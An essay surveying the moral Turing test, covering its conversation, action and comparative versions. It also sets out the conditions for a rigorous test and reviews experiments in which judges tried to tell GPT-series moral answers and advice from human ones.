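# Whether a Machine Could Pass a Moral Turing Test

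## What a moral Turing test is

A moral Turing test (MTT) is a test in which judges try to tell a machine's moral judgements, reasons or actions from a human's. The machine passes if they cannot. The test is adapted from the test of machine intelligence that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1950. It belongs to machine ethics, a field in which researchers try to give computers and robots some capacity for moral decisions. Philosophers have proposed more than one version, and because the versions measure different things, a machine can pass one and fail another with the same answers.

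### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) found the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to answer and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions both in writing to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would then be wrong as often as when the players are a man and a woman, and that comparison is the paper's pass mark. The figure people usually remember comes from Turing's separate prediction that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so a machine that only just fulfilled the prediction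 would still be identified in most games.

Turing also saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. A machine might likewise lose because it thinks differently from a person. Turing called this objection very strong but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine did play well. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks a player to add 34957 to 70764, and after about thirty seconds the player answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but making such errors would help a machine pass for a person.

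### Three versions of the moral test

The philosopher Colin Allen, with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, applied the Turing test to ethics in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). They use the term "artificial moral agent" for a computer system or robot that makes moral decisions. Anyone trying to build one needs a way to tell whether they have succeeded.

People disagree about which answers to moral questions are right, so an examiner would have to settle that before marking a machine's answer. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) opens with the standard example, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. Many people change their verdict if saving the five means pushing a bystander off a bridge. A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences,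 may see no important difference between the two cases, while a follower of Immanuel Kant, who asks what principle the agent is acting on, may see a decisive one.

Allen, Varner and Zinser's opening proposal avoids this problem. It keeps Turing's set-up but limits the conversation to morality, and the judges decide only which party is the machine. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both judge that, even if they disagree about morality. The machine passes if the judges cannot identify it more often than they would by chance.

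This conversation version relies heavily on talk. A Kantian might not mind, since Kant held that an agent's reasoning is part of what makes an act good. Others should be more concerned, because many people who behave decently explain themselves badly, and a fluent account of one's principles doesn't guarantee good behavior. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore described an action version. Judges read pairs of descriptions of actual, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine. The testers first remove every reference that would identify the agent. If the judges still identify the machine more often than chance, the machine fails.

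In both the action version and the conversation version, a machine could fail because it behaves better than people do. A judge with ordinary experience of people would quickly identify a machine that never pads an expense claim and never breaks a promise to do something more amusing. The machine would then fail the test because it was honest. This is the same problem Turing raised about arithmetic, but it is more serious here, because a wrong sum in a parlour game harms nobody, while a machine that learned to pad expense claims would have become a worse machine.

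Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), in which the judges decide whether one of the two agents is less moral than the other. The machine passes if the judges do not rate it as less moral than the human, even if they can tell which agent is the machine.

### One question scored three ways

An invented case shows the difference. A human and a machine, a robot that runs errands, are asked, "You get home from the shop and find that the cashier gave you thirty pounds too much in change. What do you do?" The human writes, "Honestly? Keep it, probably. It's a huge chain. I'd feel bad for about a day." The machine writes, "I take it back. The cashier may have to make up the shortfall, and the size of the company doesn't make the money mine." Both then do what they said they would.

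Suppose a hundred judges score the pair under each version. In the conversation version, 80 of them correctly name the machine because its answer is tidier than the human's. In the action version, they see only that one agent kept the money and the other returned it. 65 judges correctly name the machine as the one that returned it, reasoning that most people wouldn't go back. If all hundred guessed at random, between 40 and 60 would be right about 95 per cent of the time, so 65 is above chance. In the comparative version, 90 judges say that the agent who kept the money acted less morally.

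If the machine instead shrugs and keeps the money while the human returns it, the judges react to the words and actions exactly as before, but every result is reversed.

| Version | What the judges decide | Machine returns the money | Machine keeps the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Which one is the machine? | 80 of 100 right: fails | 20 of 100 right: passes |
| Action | Which one is the machine? | 65 of 100 right: fails | 35 of 100 right: passes |
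| Comparative | Is one agent less moral? | 90 of 100 name the human: passes | 90 of 100 name the machine: fails |

Judges who are right only 20 times in 100, as in the top row, can see a difference between the answers but attribute them to the wrong party. The machine still passes under a rule that counts only above-chance identification, but it passes because of the judges' expectations about machines.

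### Doubts about the comparative version

Allen, Varner and Zinser had reservations about their own proposal. When Allen and colleagues returned to it in 2006, they mentioned several problems and explained one, that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard for a machine. The comparative version only partly addresses this. It doesn't penalize a machine for being better than people, but it requires only that the machine be no worse, and people are often not very good. In the example, the machine that returned the money was compared with a person who kept it. The same machine might have tied with or lost to a more scrupulous person, so a pass means little without knowing who the human was.

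The bar can also be low because adding up the judgements can hide a serious failure. Suppose a machine behaves slightly better than its human counterpart in 99 cases and does something appalling in the hundredth. It would still score higher overall. The testers could instead require that the machine never be judged worse than the human in any case. That test is much harder, but the standard in each case is still whatever the human happened to do.

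I think the most serious problem is that asking judges which agent is less moral brings back the disagreement over moral standards that the conversation version avoided, and avoiding it was the reason for having a moral Turing test. Judges can spot a machine without sharing a view of right and wrong, but each must apply some standard to say which agent is less moral. If a panel of utilitarians and a panel of Kantians judge the bridge case, with a machine that pushes and a human who does not, the machine may pass with one panel and fail with the other.

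### Imitation, good judgement and moral agency

It helps to keep three questions apart. Can a machine imitate human moral reactions? Can it judge well? Is it a moral agent?

A moral reaction here is anything a person says or does in response to a moral case, including the verdict, reasons, hesitation and tone. The conversation version tests whether a machine can imitate all of these. The action version tests only whether it can imitate conduct, because the testers have removed the rest. The comparative version bears on whether the machine judges and acts well, or at least on whether the judges think it does.

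The errand robot that returns the money judges better than its human counterpart but is worse at imitating people. A swindler can be the reverse. He may know exactly what a kind person would say, and say it, while caring nothing for the people he is talking to. What he says would pass the test, even though nobody would want his advice.

Moral agency is a separate matter. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and be answerable for what it does. Allen and colleagues observe that an autonomous system that does harm in ignorance might be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, although its designers might be at fault. They describe the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. They leave open whether any machine could really be one, since philosophers and lawyers often take agency to require sentience and free will. The three of them disagreed about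 whether a computer with the right program could have a mind. They thought work on acceptable behaviour could go ahead regardless, and this seems right, because someone can ask whether a machine's moral talk would fool a judge without first having a theory of consciousness.

The 2000 paper is less cautious. It says that a machine the judges cannot identify is, "on this criterion, a moral agent", and so infers moral agency directly from successful imitation. Philosophers still dispute this inference. Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test* defends a modified version, in which passing the test is sufficient for acting morally.

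### What "possible" means

The question "Could anyone build a machine that passes?" is also ambiguous, and people who seem to disagree about the answer may be using "could" in different senses.

The weakest sense is logical possibility, which requires only that the description of the machine contain no contradiction. A machine that passes is logically possible because it could be a lookup table that stores the answer a particular person would give in every possible conversation and computes nothing else. Such a table is not physically possible, because the laws of nature and the available matter and energy don't allow it. With an alphabet of thirty characters, there are about 10^1477 different texts a thousand characters long, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

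A machine small enough to fit into the universe might still take far too long to answer. A problem is tractable if the time and memory needed to solve it do not grow explosively as the problem gets larger. Moral reasoning can look intractable. An agent who weighs ten options at each of twenty successive steps faces 10^20 courses of action, and a life involves many more steps than that. Allen and colleagues say that some key ethical principles appear to lie beyond effective computation for this sort of reason, because the consequences of any action are essentially limitless. They also ask how people manage to live by such a theory if no computer can apply it. People somehow reach moral verdicts in seconds or days, and a machine that imitates them has to match those verdicts rather than the ones the theory would give.

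In the most demanding sense, a machine could pass only if engineers could build it with methods they already have. In 2006 Allen and colleagues expected some moral decisions to be easy to program but thought that making others well was far beyond existing knowledge. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* (2020) is more hopeful. It proposes studying human moral thinking with principles from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and using the resulting psychology to design systems that can pass. As an example, it describes a program that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment. This is a reasonable place to start, but it is much simpler than a test in which a judge can ask about anything.

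In this report, a machine is possible in principle if logic, physical law and the limits of computation don't rule it out, whether or not present engineering could build it. The first claim to examine is that no known machine has passed a rigorous moral Turing test, meaning one with live questioning, skilled and motivated judges, enough length and data, and a machine that is trying to pass as human. The second is that a machine that would pass such a test is possible in principle. Both claims are about imitating human moral reactions, and neither implies that the machine would judge well or be a moral agent.

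The two claims are compatible but depend on different evidence. Machines' failures in experiments support the claim about known machines but barely weaken the claim about possible ones, because each failure involves only a particular machine built in a particular way. A single clean pass would refute the first claim and prove the second.

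## What makes a moral Turing test rigorous

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as clearly passing even the general Turing test, which is half a century older than the moral one. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several recent designs and adds another. In one online game, two strangers chat for two minutes and then guess whether they were talking to a person or a bot. In another design, a judge has five minutes to question a human and a machine side by side. Di Maio and colleagues put four participants in a chat room for three minutes and then asked all of them, including the machines, to identify the humans. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been answering *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) since July 2022, and at one point their combined estimate was May 2029. A two-minute chat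 between strangers would not meet that question's requirement for a long, informed and adversarial test.

The designs can give conflicting results because whether a machine passes always depends on the judge. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines "cannot distinguish" as a judge's success rate of at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small margin above guessing. A machine may meet this definition with one judge in five minutes but fail it with another judge, or with the same judge in an hour. Mitropolsky and colleagues also define a stricter standard without a judge, which requires the machine's outputs to match its target's in every possible context. They point out that nobody has a good way to test this, because there are infinitely many contexts.

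Testers therefore have to choose their judges and conditions. The requirements below come from considering how a poor imitator could pass and how a good one could fail for reasons unrelated to morality.

### Live questioning

A machine's designers can prepare it for a fixed questionnaire. But when the errand robot says it would return the thirty pounds, a live judge can ask whether it would still go back if the shop had overcharged it last week or the cashier had been rude. People's answers change with such details, often inconsistently, and a good imitator's answers must change in the same way.

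The evidence for live questioning is weaker than this argument suggests. In *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), student interrogators played 616 games, each chatting with one partner for up to five minutes and then deciding whether it was a human or an AI. Another 50 people from the same population each read 50 of the transcripts and made the same decision. The interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time and the readers 60 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.387). An earlier study by the same group found a gap of 16 points, but its readers and interrogators came from different populations.

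However, the readers saw transcripts of live interrogations, in which somebody had already asked the follow-up questions. The experiment did not include a questionnaire written in advance, which a moral Turing test needs to avoid. Rathi and colleagues also suggest that the interrogators may not have known which questions would be most revealing, in which case they wasted the advantage of live questioning. The experiment suggests that the judge need not be the person asking the questions. This is convenient for testers, since a few expert interrogators could do the questioning and a larger number of people could judge the transcripts.

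### Why length matters

A judge may learn very little from one answer. The machine might mention everybody's feelings slightly more often than people do, which a judge could notice only over many answers.

Suppose a judge who sees one answer from each party picks the machine correctly 55 per cent of the time. Treat the judge's impression of each pair as a small signal pointing towards the right party, plus random noise that follows a bell curve. After k pairs the signal is k times as large, but the noise partly cancels out and is only √k times as large. The signal has therefore grown by a factor of √k relative to the noise, so

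accuracy after k pairs = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(0.55)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into z. Φ⁻¹(0.55) is about 0.126.

| Pairs of answers | Calculation | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Φ(0.126) | 55% |
| 4 | Φ(0.251) | 60% |
| 25 | Φ(0.628) | 74% |
| 100 | Φ(1.257) | 90% |

Many published tests are near the top of this table. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave judges five minutes to divide between a human and a machine. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) report in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that the median conversation had about eight messages, four from each participant.

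By the same calculation, to keep a judge's accuracy below 55 per cent over 100 pairs, a machine must keep it below about 50.5 per cent on a single pair. A machine could do very well in quick comparisons and still miss that target by a wide margin.

The formula assumes that the cues are independent and that the judge combines them well. Neither assumption will be quite true. If the human is an unusually tidy writer, all hundred answers will mislead the judge in the same direction. A judge who forgets the first half of the conversation loses half the evidence.

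The experimental evidence on length is mixed. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) set no time limit, and half the judges took more than 12 minutes to tell a language model from a person. Judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games. But they decided when to stop, so the longer games may have been the harder ones, which would hide any benefit from extra time. Fifteen minutes may not be enough either, since UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes models that passed as human in conversations of that length. At a minute per exchange, a hundred pairs would take an hour and forty minutes, probably over several sittings.

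### Judges who can tell

Judges may perform at chance because the answers don't differ or because the judges miss the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers from people and from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to questions about short stories involving irony, deception and misunderstanding. They kept only correct answers and showed 1,920 people one pair each. A simple statistical model using twelve features of the writing, including length, punctuation and typos, identified the source 92.5 per cent of the time. The people did far worse, and those who had to pick the human answer were only slightly better than chance. They still gave weight to length, which had been a good clue with the older GPT-4 but no longer was.

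A machine that fools casual judges may still leave plenty of evidence that better ones could catch. A 2025 proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* would first find the people who are best at spotting machines and then test the machine against them. Training judges might also help. The readers in Rathi and colleagues' study did not improve over 50 transcripts, but they received no feedback until the end.

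Turing said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines, and Temtsin and colleagues followed him by excluding people from computer science and philosophy. Their amateur judges still identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, so skill is not always necessary. But when amateurs fail to identify the machine, that is only weak evidence that there was no difference to notice.

Judges also need an incentive to try to answer correctly. Rahimov and colleagues paid a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, doubling the fee, and used a quiz to remove people who hadn't read the instructions. Testers can check attention by including a machine that ought to fail. Rathi and colleagues used ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from 1966, and the readers spotted it 88 per cent of the time. ELIZA is a fairly undemanding check, and a current model with no instructions about how to sound human would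 be better.

### The two contestants

The human in Turing's game tries to help the interrogator. Some modern versions lack this feature, and in the two-minute online game some people pretended to be bots. In a moral test, a bored human who answers "depends" to everything, or who pastes in a chatbot's reply, makes the machine's task much easier. The test should therefore reward the human for being recognised as human.

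The machine must be trying to pass. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* that people could pick out GPT-4's moral evaluations, possibly because they seemed better than the human ones. Such a failure is weak evidence of whether the same model could imitate a person if it tried. The usual remedy is a persona prompt, which instructs a language model to write as a particular human character.

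Rahimov and colleagues compared a simple test with an enhanced one. In the simple test, a judge chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced test, the judge had five minutes with a machine and a human rival, and the judge and the rival both earned a bonus if the judge was right. The figures refer to correct identifications.

| | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| No persona prompt | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
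| Persona prompt | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The same model with the same persona prompt would seem to succeed in the simple test and fail in the enhanced one. The experiment can't show which change mattered, because the rival, the extra time, the quiz and the bonuses were all introduced together. The samples were also small, as was the model, Llama 3.2 1B. The simple test has a further flaw: every partner was an AI, so a judge who suspected everybody would have scored 100 per cent without any skill. That alone is a good reason to include a human rival, since a judge who must choose between two candidates gains nothing from suspecting both.

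### Style, cases and population

A moral Turing test is meant to show whether a judge can identify a machine by its moral reactions. If the judge relies on punctuation or typos instead, the result has nothing to do with morality, whether the machine passes or fails. In one example from Rathi and colleagues, a judge was completely certain that GPT-4o was human because it used "hbu" and "prob". In another, a judge was completely certain that a real person was an AI, partly because the person had taken chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving meal with friends.

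Testers can set the same length limit for both parties, correct their spelling and punctuation, and delay the machine's replies to match human typing. They should be careful about editing the answers further, because tone and hesitation are part of a moral reaction, and rewriting every answer in the same neutral prose would leave only the verdicts and reasons. Running the test with and without the clean-up would show how much of the judges' success at identifying the machine came from surface style.

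The cases should be new. Writers have discussed runaway trolleys so often that a language model could do well by repeating what people usually say about them. Nobody has a stock answer to a case in which your aunt leaves you her piano, but her cleaner says your aunt had promised it to her. The judge can then change the case by adding that the cleaner intends to sell the piano, or that your aunt was confused near the end of her life.

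Testers also need to specify which humans the machine is imitating. A student in Christchurch and a retired nurse in Lagos may react differently to the piano, so a machine might pass for one but not the other. Temtsin and colleagues recruited participants from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and instructed GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student there. Using many people from the chosen population also reduces the problem of relying on one tidy writer.

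The machine needs a fair chance to learn about that population. Mitropolsky and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose copies all know a password. An otherwise perfect imitator that has never met the agent will fail when the judge asks for the password. They therefore define a variant in which the imitator can question a copy of its target before the game. In a moral test, knowledge of a local scandal could work like the password, and a machine that failed for lack of it would have shown only that it was unfamiliar with the community.

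### Conduct as well as talk

Even a test that met all these conditions might examine only talk. In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, Thomas and Hussain (2023) distinguish attributing a moral predicate, such as calling an act wrong, from performing a morally relevant act. Someone at a laptop can correctly say that it is good when one man helps another, without ever helping anyone. Arnold and Scheutz had earlier criticized the test's reliance on conversation on related grounds. Thomas and Hussain think the action version has the same defect, because describing an act doesn't guarantee that the agent performs it.

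The objection to the conversation version is right, because a machine can say it would return money without returning any. The objection to the action version is weaker, since Allen, Varner and Zinser specified that the test use descriptions of actual actions. People often judge each other from reports, and the difficulty is making sure that the reports are true. Testers could address this by putting the human and the machine in the same situation, with real money to divide or a tedious promise to keep, and recording what happens. Without such records, a pass supports only the claim that the machine can imitate what people say about morality.

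### When a result counts as a pass

Experimenters often make the mistake of treating a machine as indistinguishable if judges do not beat chance by a statistically significant amount. A small experiment may miss even a large difference. With 20 judgements, the judges need at least 15 correct for a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. If their true accuracy is 65 per cent, they will fall short about three times in four. Counting a non-significant result as a pass therefore makes smaller tests easier to pass.

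*Who are you?* (2026) reports almost exactly these numbers. Judges had to tell an author from an AI impersonating him, and they were right in 13 of 20 rounds. That is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.26), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 43 to 82 per cent, so the judges may have been guessing or may have been very good. The paper therefore does not claim that the AI was indistinguishable from the author.

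An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The testers first choose a margin, say 5 points either side of 50 per cent, and the machine passes only if the data rule out accuracy below 45 and above 55. In practice, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval has to fit between those limits. If true accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, the number of independent judgements needed is about

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 860.

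The 1.645 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of passing a machine whose true accuracy is at one of the limits, and the 1.282 to an 80 per cent chance of passing a machine that deserves to pass. The 0.25 is the variance of a single guess between two options. If true accuracy is 52 per cent, the required number of guesses rises to about 1,700.

Long conversations also make small advantages easier to detect. If the cues are independent, an advantage of half a percentage point on single pairs becomes five points over a hundred pairs. To rule out the half-point advantage by showing judges one pair at a time, testers would need about 86,000 judgements. Those judgements must also be independent, because fifty people reading the same transcript provide much less information than fifty reading different ones.

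An equivalence test would also fail a machine if judges mistook it for the human too often, as Jones and Bergen's judges did with GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of games. Rahimov and colleagues say such a result means the experiment was done incorrectly, but it may only mean that the judges have outdated ideas about machines. Practice rounds with feedback would give them a chance to correct those ideas.

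### A checklist

- An interrogator questions both parties live and chooses the follow-up questions.
- Each judgement rests on many exchanges, ideally around a hundred.
- The judges have already shown that they can spot current machines, and they earn more for being right.
- The human rival earns more for being recognised, and the machine has instructions to pass as human.
- Both parties work under the same limits on length and style.
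- The cases are new, and the testers state which population the humans come from.
- Judges see records of what both parties did, if the claim covers conduct.
- The testers choose a margin in advance and collect enough independent judgements to show that accuracy lies within it.

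## Results of tests with human judges

In three sets of experiments, well over a thousand people have tried to tell a language model's written moral answers from a human's. The judges beat chance in two of the three sets. In all three, they read finished answers and could not ask questions, which departs from the checklist. Machines have passed some tests with live questioning, but the questions were not about morality.

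### How often judges identified the machine

Aharoni, Fernandes and their colleagues used ten short descriptions of bad behaviour. Five involved harm, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Students on an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and raters picked the best answers. The experimenters gave GPT-4 the same questions with a length limit and kept its first replies. They then showed the ten pairs of answers to 286 American adults, who knew that one answer in each pair came from a chatbot and had to say which.

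Averaged over the ten scenarios, the judges were right 71 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 58 per cent for a case of arson to 82 per cent for a case about trying on a shirt in a shop. Aharoni and Fernandes had predicted that judges would do no better than chance, but after correction for running ten tests, the arson case was the only one in which they did not do significantly better. The result rests on just ten machine answers and ten human ones, and recruiting more judges would not have changed this limitation.

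Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, used far more text. They gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and ran two older OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family 30 times each on the same scenarios. Each answer was a yes or no with a written reason. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal moral dilemmas, like diverting the trolley, or personal ones, like pushing the bystander off the bridge. Then 153 judges read about 46 answers each, one at a time, and earned a small bonus for every correct identification.

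The judges were right 64 per cent of the time when the machine answers came from text-davinci-002 and 71 per cent of the time when they came from its successor, text-davinci-003, so the more advanced model was, if anything, easier to spot. With text-davinci-003, judges also did better on moral scenarios than on non-moral ones, which might suggest that morality is especially hard to imitate. But in the GPT-4 experiment, judges did slightly worse on harmful acts (about 70 per cent) than on breaches of convention (about 73 per cent). The two comparisons differ somewhat, because a breach of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, still raises a question about how to behave, while a non-moral scenario, such as buying a computer, does not. Together, the results don't clearly show whether machines are easier to spot on moral questions than on others.

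Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) reported the conflicting result in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They had GPT-4 answer fifty questions from ten advice columns, including Dear Abby and the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. About 400 people each read one question with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's. Only 54 per cent correctly identified GPT-4's answer, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.29). GPT-4's answers were about twice as long as the columnists', so Howe and colleagues repeated the survey with a word limit, and 49 per cent answered correctly.

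That second figure is the closest any of these moral tests came to a pass. With 400 judgements, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 53 per cent, so its lower end is right at the edge of a five-point margin. However, about eight people read each pair, so the judgements were not fully independent. Each judge also saw only one pair, which is very little to go on. Many of the questions were about manners or office life, so the survey was only partly a test of moral reactions.

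GPT-4 escaped detection in the advice-column surveys, although judges often identified it in the students' experiment. The difference seems more likely to come from the human competition than from GPT-4's instructions. Columnists write polished and considered prose for a living, so polish did not help judges pick out the machine. The judges in the students' experiment also saw ten pairs, and had already read them all once before they had to identify the machine, which gave them a chance to notice what the chatbot's answers had in common. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) suggests that GPT-4 may have been detectable against the students because nobody had told it to mimic a human expert, but nobody had told it to do so in the advice-column surveys either.

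The judges who couldn't identify GPT-4's answers still strongly preferred them to the columnists', and rated them as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, even when the lengths matched. They could see a difference between the two answers, but couldn't use it to tell which was GPT-4's.

### What gave the machine away

Aharoni and Fernandes suspect that GPT-4 failed the test partly because its answers were better. The judges first rated the answers without being told that a machine had written some of them, and they rated GPT-4's higher on most qualities. Only seven of the 286 judges guessed at that stage that some answers were not human. Once the judges were told, they may have used the difference in quality as a clue.

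When explaining their choices, about 70 per cent of the judges also said that the answers differed in word choice, and the same proportion mentioned length. More than two-thirds remarked at least once that the machine's answer was more rational or less emotional. On the robbery, for instance, the student wrote that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 wrote of a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Judges gave these explanations afterwards and may have been wrong about what had swayed them. But GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324 for the human answers, so length was a real clue to which answer was the machine's.

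In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the machines' answers differed from people's in several ways that have little to do with morality. They were longer, had fewer typing errors, used "I" less often and tended to repeat the question. When asked whether it was appropriate to abandon an injured man to protect a car's leather upholstery, text-davinci-003 began by repeating almost the whole question with "not" added. Judges learned to treat the word "appropriate" as a sign of a machine.

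Judges tended to attribute an answer to a machine if it used cost-benefit vocabulary, such as "save" and "lives". They may have expected computers to be utilitarians. Yet the models' verdicts were no more utilitarian than people's, and on the personal dilemmas text-davinci-003's answers were less favorable than the human participants' to sacrificing one person for several. A machine's explanations can therefore sound machine-written even when its verdicts match people's.

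Garcia and colleagues also threw out answers such as "maybe" or "it depends", because they needed a definite yes or no. This removed evidence of hesitation, a large part of how people react to a dilemma. Nobody can tell from the remaining answers whether the models hesitated over the same cases as people.

The finding that has attracted most comment is that judges agreed less with answers they thought were machine-made, whoever had actually written them. Garcia and colleagues think this is because people favour their own group, so the label "AI" alone puts them off. But the experiment recorded the judges' beliefs and did not assign them, so liking an answer could just as well have led judges to conclude that a person had written it.

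On either reading, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges identified GPT-4 because its answers were too good. If judges attribute the answers they like to humans, better answers should make a machine harder to identify. A judge could perhaps find an answer suspiciously rational without liking it any more, but the judges in the GPT-4 experiment also said they agreed with the machine more often than with the student. The simplest explanation is that the machine's style gave it away and that the quality of its moral reasoning mattered less than Aharoni and Fernandes supposed.

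### Whether the machine's answers were better

The blind ratings amount to a comparative moral Turing test, and GPT-4 passed it. Judges answered ten questions about each pair, such as which writer was more virtuous, and could express no preference. They rated GPT-4 significantly higher on intelligence, rationality, trustworthiness, virtue and fairness, and more often chose it as the better person. There was no significant difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

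The machine's advantage was consistent but modest. Each quality had a score from −10 to 10, based on how many of the ten pairs went to each side. The median judge favoured the machine by three points on intelligence but only one on virtue, meaning the judge preferred the machine in one more pair than the human. The humans were also beginners at philosophy, although the experimenters had chosen their best work.

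Dillion and colleagues set a harder test in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), comparing advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from a representative sample of Americans and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the column The Ethicist. Meincke and colleagues, summarising the results, say that people rated the model's advice above both the sample's and Appiah's on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness. They warn that some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. If so, the model could have learned from the answers it was compared with. In their own comparison, which used columns published after GPT-4's release, participants still preferred the machine's advice in 57 per cent of choices.

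A published reply to the GPT-4 experiment, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style. This is plausible. Aharoni and Fernandes had already conceded that style and content are hard to separate, because readers infer a writer's meaning from word choice.

The other experiments rule out the simplest form of the explanation. GPT-4 kept its lead over the columnists when its answers were not longer than theirs. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, neither length nor typing errors predicted whether judges agreed with an answer. GPT-4 also compared well with Appiah even when the experimenters gave it one of his replies as a model, to keep the style similar. But style includes much more than length and spelling, and the same considerations can seem wiser when they are presented in order and in confident prose.

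Some evidence also supports the reply. When Garcia and colleagues had a model rewrite the text-davinci-002 answers in a plainer, sloppier style, the result on the personal dilemmas changed from a tendency to favour machine answers to neutral. But the rewriting also limited each answer to 120 characters, so it must have removed some of the reasons as well as the polished style.

This dispute matters a great deal for the comparative test. If judges were rewarding good prose, GPT-4 showed that it could write better than first-year students, and its pass is weak evidence that it makes better moral judgments than they do. The dispute matters little for a test of imitation, since a machine that judges recognise by its style has still failed.

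### When the machine tries to pass

The machine had no instructions to deceive the judge in any of the three moral tests. The closest to such an instruction was the prompt used to rewrite a set of GPT-3.5 answers. It asked for simple language and occasional spelling mistakes, and included three real human answers to imitate. The rewritten answers no longer differed from the human ones in length or typing errors. A new group of 77 judges correctly identified the source less than 60 per cent of the time, though still significantly more often than chance.

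That is a large improvement from a very simple trick, but the machine would still fail a longer test. If the true rate was 58 per cent for a single answer, the earlier formula gives about 84 per cent for 25 answers from the same source and about 98 per cent for 100.

Some general Turing tests have gone further by letting judges ask questions live and having the machine play a character. Jones and Bergen published the fullest version of their study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Judges chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, over its human rival 73 per cent of the time when a prompt told it to act as an introverted, nerdy student at home in internet culture. Without that persona, they chose it 36 per cent of the time, so whether the model passed depended on its prompt. Jones and Bergen also ran a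 replication with fifteen-minute conversations.

The transcripts contained more evidence than the judges used. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), computer programs read 557 pairs of these conversations and tried to identify the human in each pair. The original judges had been right in 55 per cent of pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, was right in 89 per cent, and the persona prompt hardly affected its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, was right in 78 per cent overall, but its accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 59 per cent when the machine had a persona. Hager and colleagues note that the best detectors came out after the models they were detecting and may have been trained on similar text, so the comparison is a little unfair to the humans.

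GPTZero would be a poor judge for a moral test because it relies on surface style. But the result shows that GPT-4.5 fooled ordinary people with text that could still be distinguished from human text.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Finnish experiment to test whether this success depended on English and on American judges. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. To avoid relying on their own skill at writing prompts, they asked ChatGPT to write its own persona. The persona was a young Finn typing quickly on a phone, with instructions to be a little inconsistent and to avoid "excessively balanced and analytical argumentation".

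In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because it does not differ significantly from chance, which is the lenient rule criticised earlier. With the undecided verdicts left out, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35 to 67 per cent, so the judges as a group may have had a useful ability to reach the right verdict or none at all.

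The cues the judges relied on are more informative than the score. In 23 rounds they took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human, and they were right in only two. They did somewhat better when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the judges had outdated ideas about what a machine could write. Such judges don't meet the checklist's requirement that judges first show they can spot current machines.

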